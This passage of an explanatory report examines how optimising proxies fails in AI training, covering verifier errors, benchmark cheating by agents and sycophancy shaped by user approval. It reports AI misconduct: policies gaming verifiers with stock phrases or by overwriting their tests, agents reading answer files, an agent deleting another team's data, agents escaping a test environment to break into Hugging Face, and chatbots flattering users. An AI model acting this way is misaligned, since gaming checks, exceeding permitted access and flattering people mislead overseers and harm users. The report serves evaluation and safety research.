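Those patches came from deliberate attacks, but Rajan found similar ones in ordinary training data. Developers had trained a coding agent on patches that passed their tests. An AI reviewer examined 873 of these patches and judged 6.9 per cent to be wrong. One patch made an exception for the exact path that the test checked. Another detected the test's random numbers and returned answers from a stored table, much as Volkswagen's software detected a laboratory test.

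Test suites can also reject correct programs. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which at least 59.4 per cent of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks had tests that did this. When Rajan had a language model write extra tests to block wrong patches, 61.9 per cent of the new tests failed on the correct fix. Proof checkers can guarantee that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

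Language models that act as judges tend to accept responses they should reject, though not always. The table shows error rates that Gupta and Joshi collected from several studies. MATH-500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and a rubric is a list of criteria for marking a response.

| Verifier | Material | Wrong responses accepted (%) | Correct responses rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer matcher | MATH-500 | 0 | 10.4 |
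| Language model as judge | MATH-500 | 33.6 | 16.2 |
| AceMath-7B reward model | Test problems with altered answers | 2.0 | 39.2 |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Medicine | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Weak judge with a rubric | Science | 19.8 | 4.4 |

Some language-model judges have also approved a response that consisted of a single colon. In tests of two older models, symbols and stock opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to accept wrong responses 80.6 per cent of the time on average, and GPT-4o 14.6 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues found that simple tricks, such as empty characters or garbled text, easily fooled judges that write out their reasoning, but judges that give only a verdict were much harder to fool.

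### Random errors

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. Suppose a verifier accepts wrong responses with probability p and rejects correct ones with probability q, and the policy answers correctly with probability c. A correct response earns 1 − q on average and a wrong one earns p. The average reward is therefore

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)p = p + Jc, where J = 1 − p − q.

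Subtracting this average gives the signal that training uses, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation:

correct response: (1 − q) − (p + Jc) = J(1 − c)

wrong response: p − (p + Jc) = −Jc.

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, which gives values of 1 − c and −c. Random errors multiply both values by J. As long as J is positive, this changes the strength of the signal but not its direction.

Suppose a verifier accepts 10 per cent of wrong responses (p = 0.1) and rejects 20 per cent of correct ones (q = 0.2), so that J = 1 − p − q = 0.7. If a policy is right 40 per cent of the time, its average reward is 0.38. A correct response scores on average 0.42 above that, compared with 0.6 under a perfect verifier, and a wrong one scores 0.28 below it, compared with 0.4. The gap between correct and wrong responses is therefore 70 per cent of what it would be without errors, or about 71 per cent after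 dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used this quantity to predict how training would go. If J is positive, the policy improves. If J is zero, the verifier is no better than chance and the policy drifts. If J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, and the policy gets worse. Their experiments on Python programming supported these predictions.

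The type of error matters even when J is the same. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the share of wrong responses eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² after training time t if the verifier never rejects correct responses, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Ten times as much training would cut the share of wrong responses by a factor of 100 in the first case and 10 in the second. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, however, accepting wrong responses did more damage than rejecting correct ones. With J at 0.3, policies scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

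Training can succeed despite a lot of random error in the rewards. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025), researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B model on mathematics problems. They reversed the rewards for a random 40 per cent of questions, so that every wrong answer to those questions earned 1 and every correct answer 0. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.0, compared with 75.9 when all the rewards were correct. J is −1 for the reversed questions and 1 for the others, so its average was 0.2. When the researchers reversed the rewards for half of the questions, the average was zero and training failed.

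This result probably overstates how well other models would cope. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 per cent of questions had reversed rewards, although with an average J of 0.4 it should only have learned more slowly. Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen without checking any answers, rewarding it for phrases such as "First I need to". Its score reached 70.2 per cent before declining, which suggests that training mostly brought out abilities the model already had. The test problems may also have been in Qwen's training data. A closely related Qwen model could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, while Llama could complete 3.8 per cent.

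### Errors that a policy can learn to cause

A systematic error depends on some feature of the problem or the response, so its rate can change as the policy learns. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models to add and subtract long decimals. A program could check these answers perfectly, so the researchers could add a single flaw to the verifier and still measure true accuracy. The table shows some of their results.

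| Verifier | Qwen accuracy (%) | OLMo accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

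Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by about three percentage points, while accepting every response that contained "python" lowered it by 85. The policy learned to write what looked like Python code followed by made-up output instead of working out the sum. When the verifier accepted responses containing "Certainly", the policy usually put the word in front of sound arithmetic. Once nearly every response contained the word, the verifier accepted them all, and the policy had little left to learn from.

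How much harm a phrase did depended largely on how often the policy used it at the start and whether responses containing it were better or worse than average. Egashira and colleagues measured the second factor with the "conditional advantage", the average advantage, under a perfect verifier, of responses containing the phrase. They trained 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the flaw. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage caused collapse. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually stopped progress early, even when they were rare at first. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear and did no harm.

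The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, −0.13 and −0.14, but "reason step by" appeared in 12.8 per cent of responses at the start and "let me verify" in 5.9 per cent. Accuracy ended at 2 per cent with "reason step by" and 89 per cent with "let me verify".

This is probably because the phrase becomes less useful as the policy improves. If the policy solves 20 per cent of problems, a phrase that guarantees acceptance raises its expected reward by 0.8. If it solves 90 per cent, the phrase adds only 0.1. A common phrase can take over before the policy has learned any arithmetic, but a rare one may not spread before the policy improves.

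The same reasoning fits the finding that the policy did not exploit the flaw when the verifier accepted responses containing "python" only half the time. At that rate, a wrong answer containing the word earns 0.5 on average, which is better than trying to solve the problem only while the policy solves fewer than half of the problems. When the verifier accepted 80 per cent of such responses, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 training steps.

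The verifier's initial error rate is therefore a poor guide to the damage it does in training. When Egashira and colleagues changed the verifier to accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it initially accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies ended up worse. The same flaw can also affect two models differently. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python", so the flaw triggered by that word had no effect on it.

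Systematic false negatives did less harm, because a policy can learn to avoid whatever the verifier rejects. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

These experiments used artificial flaws in one simple task, but policies have also exploited natural flaws. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against a language-model judge that could be fooled by stock opening phrases. Eventually, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. Huang and colleagues trained a judge to recognise correct answers more accurately, but the policy learned to fool it. A policy trained with a judge that gave only verdicts showed no reward hacking.

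### Flaws that training did not exploit

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a direct experiment with a flawed test suite that developers use. MBPP is a set of short programming tasks with about three tests per task, and an extended version has about 105 per task. Zhang trained the same small model on the same 250 tasks, using the original tests in some runs and the additional ones in others. Zhang chose the main comparisons in advance so that the results could not influence the choice.

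The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new tasks, however, the models trained with the additional tests were only 0.20 points better, and a difference above 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. The false positive rate did not grow during training. Zhang examined the 2,821 programs that only the original tests had accepted and found that about half were wrong.

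The policy probably had no simple exploit to learn. In the largest group of errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and untrained models already made these mistakes. A weak test that accepts one wrong program for one task does not reward a habit that works on other tasks. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for a few hundred steps. A larger model might discover a general exploit, such as recognising the tests.

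Models do not always hack their reward, even when they have an obvious opportunity. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, policies could overwrite the program that tested them, and two of eight learned to do so. Researchers then gave six models initial training on examples, 1.2 per cent of which contained such hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed.

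A developer who sees only the rewards may be unable to tell these cases apart. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the observations available during training are generally not enough to detect errors that the checker accepts, although auditing answers for correctness can help.

### Cheating by AI agents

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Besides writing a response that fools a verifier, it may be able to find the answers or change the test. The American standards agency NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent solves a task using information that the test's designers did not intend it to have.

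The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The rates below come from Gray Swan and from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

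| Model | Developer | Average rate of cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

The large differences suggest that frequent cheating is avoidable, since two of Google's models have cheating rates of 8.0 and 62.8 per cent. Small differences mean less, because a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24 would average 0.8 per cent. The test does not show why a model cheats, so these rates are not evidence that flawed verifiers caused the behaviour.

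Cheating can substantially inflate an agent's apparent ability on difficult tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), a digest of METR's findings, 16 per cent of successes on hard tasks involved cheating. An agent that passed 50 of 100 such tasks, but cheated on 16 per cent of those passes, would have solved only 42 legitimately.

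*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found a higher rate of cheating among 22 models tested on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5 per cent of tasks on average, but they cheated on 37.1 per cent of those passes, so the honest success rate was 26.1 per cent. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files. Models may be more likely to cheat on cybersecurity tasks than on most others, because these tasks involve finding ways into a system.

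In a prominent case in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to InternetUA, the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, apparently to get a better score. OpenAI later published its own account, and METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published an independent assessment. The show notes for the podcast episode *What I learned from cheating clankers* (Wilson, 2026) list both.

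Learning to cheat may also lead to other misconduct. Zhang cites 2025 work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that learning to hack a reward can make a model much more broadly misaligned. According to InternetUA, an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Verifier errors may not always have this effect. Zhang notes that the wrong programs in the MBPP experiment looked like honest attempts, and that the spread of misconduct seems to depend on the model learning something it treats as cheating. The MBPP experiment did not test this explanation.

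### When the instructions are ambiguous

Some apparent cheating may come from a reasonable reading of an unclear instruction. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model played chess against a strong program. Astra was told that this was an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the computer. Astra used it in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

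Hoang then added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. The definition did not forbid using the engine, but Astra used the engine in none of five runs and lost every game. When asked for "your own reasoning" instead of "your ability", Astra used the engine in one of ten runs. Developers train such models to use tools, so Astra might have treated the engine as part of its ability.

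Five runs is a small sample, and a model that used the engine 45 per cent of the time would still avoid it in all five about one time in 20. The change from 20 out of 20 is still too large to attribute to chance, and the one-in-ten result supports the same conclusion. Hoang accepts that a test of chess ability implies that the player should choose its own moves, but distinguishes missing an implied rule from knowingly breaking one.

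Brendan Long replied in a comment on the post that this distinction does little to reassure users. A misunderstanding can do as much damage as deliberate cheating, even if the remedy is different. Hoang could try 41 versions of the instructions and see which worked, but someone who gives an agent a real task needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intended.

Clear rules also do not eliminate cheating. When Kouremetis told models to solve the tasks legitimately, listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under some of the stricter instructions. The threat of failure may have contributed as much to the drop as the clearer wording, so the drop does not show how much of the original cheating was due to misunderstanding.

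The UK's AI Security Institute counts an action as cheating only if it goes outside a task's scope or the task's rules explicitly prohibit it. All five of the leading models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules but made exceptions for itself. Ambiguous instructions do not plausibly explain those cases.

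## User approval as a measure of chatbot quality

Many requests to a chatbot, such as for advice about a quarrel or comments on an email, have no stored answer to check the response against. Developers can instead measure how often users approve of the responses. Users usually prefer better responses, but they also like praise and agreement, and they overlook errors that take effort to find. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it flatters users or agrees with them when it should correct them.

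### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025).

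The update combined several changes, including new ways to use feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose an honest response scores 1 on the main signal and a flattering one scores 0.7, while their user ratings are 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have a quarter of the total weight, the honest response scores higher overall, 0.875 to 0.75. If another quarter of the weight then moves from the main signal to signals with the same bias as user ratings, the flattering response scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75.

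OpenAI's offline tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

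The user trial was a weak check because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. If users' ratings favour flattery, they will favour it in both training and the trial. Researchers who doubted American state test results could compare them with a separate national test, but OpenAI had no such measure of sycophancy.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, and block releases over problems such as deception or personality even when user trials look good. It also planned to weigh users' long-term satisfaction more heavily. That may help if people tire of flattery, but long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval. OpenAI published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed compared with the other changes.

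### Wrong answers that persuade

Users noticed the flattery within days, but errors in a long argument or a program are harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes such errors more convincing. They trained one small model to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They trained another to write Python programs.

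For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

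Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the answers, at three minutes per answer, and ten students to judge the programs, at ten minutes per program. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether a response came from before or after the training. The table shows how often they were wrong overall and how often they approved a wrong response.

| Task and reward | All errors before (%) | All errors after (%) | Wrong responses approved before (%) | Wrong responses approved after (%) |
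|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were correct hardly more often. With the first reward model, evaluators did worse than if they had picked between the two answers at random. They used the full three minutes for the questions and wrote slightly more tests for the programs than before, so they had not become careless.

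When the trained models defended a wrong answer, they made up more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less often. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the reward, the models improved and misled people far less often, so the cause was probably the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the models had only 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

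### How much votes favour agreement

More recent studies suggest that human votes only partly explain sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three public datasets of human choices between responses. In votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred response agreed with the user more than its rival did in 28.4 per cent of cases and less in 19.8 per cent, a margin of 8.6 points. The margin was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, for which people in five countries judged the responses.

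Some of this preference for agreement is reasonable, because users are often right. In Chatbot Arena, the margin was 14.2 points when users made valid factual claims, but 23.4 points when they made invalid claims about morals or relationships. In Community Alignment, the margin for those invalid claims was −2.3 points. Votes can therefore reward agreement with invalid claims, but how much they do so depends on who votes and what the organisers ask them to judge.

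*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models. After the models learned to imitate example responses, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92 per cent of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

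This does not entirely rule out human approval as a cause of sycophancy. Other AI models had written many of the example responses, and those models had gone through preference training. The GPT-4o update also shows that a change in rewards can make a model noticeably more sycophantic, even if most of the sycophancy in other models comes from something else.

Giving a model information about the user can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so in general.

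### Ranking chatbots by public vote

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, shows users two anonymous responses to their prompt and has them vote on which is better. It turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that developers use to train reward models, but on a different scale, where a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64 per cent of votes. A high rank brings publicity, so developers have a reason to optimise for rank.

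*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

Publishing the best of several scores inflates it even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose each has a true score of 1,200, but luck in the voting makes the measured score either 1,190 or 1,210, with equal probability. A single variant scores 1,200 on average. The better of two scores 1,190 only if both are unlucky, which happens a quarter of the time, so the published score averages

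0.25 × 1,190 + 0.75 × 1,210 = 1,205.

If the luck instead follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 10 variants averages about 1,215 and the best of 27 about 1,220. Manheim and Garrabrant call this selection for noise "regressional failure".

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. But this supports the criticism, because a company could exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score.

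Arena argues more convincingly that the effect is small and temporary, because new votes after release are not subject to the same selection. If the best of 27 variants starts at 1,220 and then collects nine times as many new votes as it had in testing, its score falls to about 1,202. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said the gain would fade as more votes came in. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 52 per cent of votes.

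Singh and colleagues had reported much larger gains from a simulation, but their figures were inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points for 10 variants, and another gives about 50 points for 20. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. Noise of about 10 points could not produce gains that large, which would require real differences in how much voters like the variants.

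If the variants differ, private testing can help a developer find the most popular one. Arena's operators defended this in a statement quoted by The Decoder, saying it was positive if testing helped models "optimize for millions of people's preferences". It is positive only to the extent that those preferences reflect quality. New votes will correct a score inflated by luck, but a variant that wins by flattering voters will keep its advantage however many people vote.

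Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was such a specialised variant. Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference. Arena also promised to add the publicly available version to the ranking.

Access to Arena's data may also give companies an advantage. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it. When the researchers trained a model on a mix that was 70 per cent Arena data, its win rate on a related test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the result does not show what would happen with human voters. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes in the ranking. Arena said that any developer could test variants, and that it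 had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score and to limit how many variants a company could test at once, for example to three. Arena has done neither. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants, see the results in private and withdraw a model before testing ends. But Arena now marks a model's score as preliminary until the model has received enough new votes after its release. A company that wants a score before the public release must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

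### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) tested four chatbots on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Most tests used posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. Klem and Peters counted a response as sycophantic if it validated the writer, avoided direct criticism or accepted the writer's account without question. They also gave the models both sides of the same conflict, and counted it as sycophantic if a model cleared both.

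They tested each model in the consumer app and through the programming interface (API) that developers and most researchers use. The table combines all four measures.

| Model | Sycophantic in the app (%) | Sycophantic through the API (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6 | 63.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8 | 45.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.5 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4 | 47.1 |

Studies that use only the API may therefore underestimate how much sycophancy the public encounters. But the rates probably include some harmless responses, since gentle criticism can be ordinary politeness.

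The results also depend heavily on the kind of sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) tested how often 17 models reversed their stance on a topic. Gemini 3 Flash did so on 5.3 per cent of topics, and the much smaller Mistral-7B on 55.7 per cent. Models with higher Arena scores tended to reverse less often, which is evidence against the idea that voters simply reward sycophancy. But the votes need not be the cause, because more capable models may both win more votes and reverse less often.

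Newer models also vary widely in how sycophantic they are in longer conversations. *FIGS* (2026) rated 390 conversations for most models and 386 for Claude Fable 5.1. With ordinary instructions, Claude Fable 5.1 was sycophantic in 49.2 per cent of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in about 64 per cent. The most severe rating went to 81 of Gemini's conversations, 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, 31 of Claude's and 12 of GPT-6 Astra's. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards more flattery or agreement in newer models.

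### Whether users prefer sycophancy

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers to factual questions. The model's final accuracy was 81.9 per cent when it was told to put accuracy first, 59.6 per cent without special instructions and 8.7 per cent when it was told to put agreement first. On ordinary questions without pressure, all versions did about equally well.

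Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions with one of the versions. On a five-point scale, they rated their satisfaction with the accurate version at 3.76 on average, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. They also trusted the accurate version less than the ordinary one and found it the least respectful of all the versions. However, they rated the deliberately sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one. A developer may therefore gain nothing by making a chatbot even more agreeable, but could lose approval by making it less so.

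Other experiments have had similar results. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes one by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People enjoyed an agreeable version more than a challenging one and were keener to use it again, but those who talked to the challenging version felt they had learned more. An ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the agreeable one.

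*AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a Stanford University experiment with 2,405 people in which a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people surer that they were right in a conflict and less willing to apologise or make up. They nevertheless trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. They approved of a model that had made things worse for them, and probably for the other person in the conflict.

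None of this shows that people knowingly prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and satisfaction in different tasks, and their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how often it agreed. Users may have disliked its bluntness rather than its disagreement.

*FIGS* suggests that developers can partly separate sycophancy from appropriate validation. Instructions to stick to the facts cut Claude Fable 5.1's rate of sycophancy from 49.2 to 7.3 per cent, but raised its failure rate in conversations that called for some validation from 1.8 to 12.8 per cent. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that failure rate rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. More carefully written instructions kept such failures at or below 1.8 per cent in all four models tested with them. They reduced sycophancy by less than the purely factual instructions did, although the results were close for GPT-6 Astra, whose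 rate of sycophancy was 8.2 per cent with the more careful instructions and 3.1 per cent with the factual ones.

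## What the cases share and when optimising a proxy does harm

In all eight cases, from money targets to chatbot ratings, a proxy stopped reliably measuring what people wanted, but the damage varied greatly. Defaults on American mortgages rose sharply, whereas the four-hour target probably saved lives even though hospitals gamed it. The table compares the cases, listing only the main mechanisms from Manheim and Garrabrant because most cases involve several.

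| Case | Proxy | True objective | Who optimises | Main mechanism | Effect on true objective | How people found the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money targets | Growth of M3 | Low inflation without a slump | Government and Bank of England | Causal | Inflation fell, mostly for other reasons; unemployment rose | Equations misforecast M3; M3 and inflation diverged |
| School tests | State test scores | Knowledge and skills | Teachers and schools | Adversarial | Improved in mathematics, by less than scores; worsened for some weak pupils | Separate test without stakes |
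| Hospital waits | Share of patients dealt with in time | Better and faster care | Hospital and ambulance trusts | Adversarial | Mostly improved; worsened for some patients | Audits, surveys, spikes at the limit |
| Emissions tests | Laboratory emissions | Low emissions on the road | Carmakers | Adversarial | CO2 improved, by less than official figures | Road tests and fuel records |
| Mortgages | Default risk predicted from reported figures | Loans that borrowers repay | Lenders | Causal | Worsened | Defaults exceeded predictions |
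| Reward models | Learned score | Responses people prefer | Training, best-of-n sampling | Regressional and extremal | Improved, then usually stalled or worsened | Gold reward model, human judges |
| Verifiers | Accepted answers | Correct answers | Training, AI agents | Causal | Improved with random errors; collapsed with some learnable ones | Exact or stricter checks |
| User approval | Ratings and votes | Helpful, accurate responses | Developers, training | Regressional and causal | Stalled or worsened | Users' complaints, checks of accuracy |

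People discovered nearly every failure through a second measurement that carried no reward, such as the national school assessment or readings from instruments on a car's exhaust. In most cases, the proxy itself kept improving.

Whether a proxy did harm also depends on what the outcome is compared with. European cars' real CO2 emissions fell by much less than the official figures, but they did fall. A proxy can leave people worse off than a perfect measure would but still better off than they were before. Several theorems describe when optimising a proxy does harm, and they do not all use the same comparison.

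### Features the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system whose objective covers only some of the things its designer cares about. In the model, the world is a list of attributes, each with a lower bound. The designer's utility rises with each attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. The proxy depends on only some of the attributes. The system changes the world gradually, raising the proxy as far as the resource limit allows.

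Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends at its lower bound. If an ignored attribute were still above its lower bound, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, none of which can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement start at 3 and diversity and well-being start at 6, so utility starts at 18. The proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement only, and the system raises these two equally at the expense of the others. Utility peaks at 20, when all four attributes are 5. It falls to 16 when revenue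 and engagement reach 7 and the others fall to 1. When the system then reduces the others to zero, the proxy rises only from 14 to 14.1, while utility falls from 16 to 14.1.

A second theorem gives a condition, called compactness, under which utility can fall below any level. For any chosen level of utility, the states that respect the resource limit and reach that level must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or worse than the chosen level. Optimisation then pushes utility below that level, provided that some ignored attribute can fall far enough. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns are enough to ensure compactness, meaning that each further unit of an attribute adds less and less utility for the resources it uses.

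Without diminishing returns, an incomplete proxy can be harmless. Suppose that x + y cannot exceed 5, that true value is x + 2y and that the proxy is y. A unit of y always replaces one unit of x and is worth twice as much, so maximising y by reducing x to zero also maximises true value.

The model fits the eye hospital that cancelled follow-up appointments to meet its target for new patients. But it assumes that increasing an attribute left out of the proxy always uses up resources, which excludes attributes that help each other, such as reading and history. It also assumes that the optimiser cares only about the proxy and never stops optimising it, whereas the teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example takes some pride in the work that tests don't measure.

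### Worse than the start or worse than the best

Compactness is both too weak and too strong, according to Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*. Neth's example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can fall below zero. True value is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the resource limit is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each extra unit of a feature therefore uses twice as many resources as the one before. The best attainable state has both features at about 3.32, for a value of 6.64. An optimiser that maximises only happiness ends with no beauty, so 2^x = 19 and x is about 4.25.

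Suppose the optimiser starts with both features at 3 and uses up spare resources before it sacrifices any beauty. The table shows its path.

| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

If both features start at 2 instead, true value starts at 4. The optimiser can raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, which brings true value to 6. It then follows the same path down to 4.25. The optimiser goes well past the best point on its route, but true value still ends slightly higher than it began.

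Compactness holds for both starting points, so it cannot explain why one ends in a loss and the other in a gain. The second ends in a gain only because beauty cannot fall below zero. A reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, had already noted that the result depends on how bad outcomes can get. The reviewer summarised the theorem as showing, roughly, that an optimal agent does arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad.

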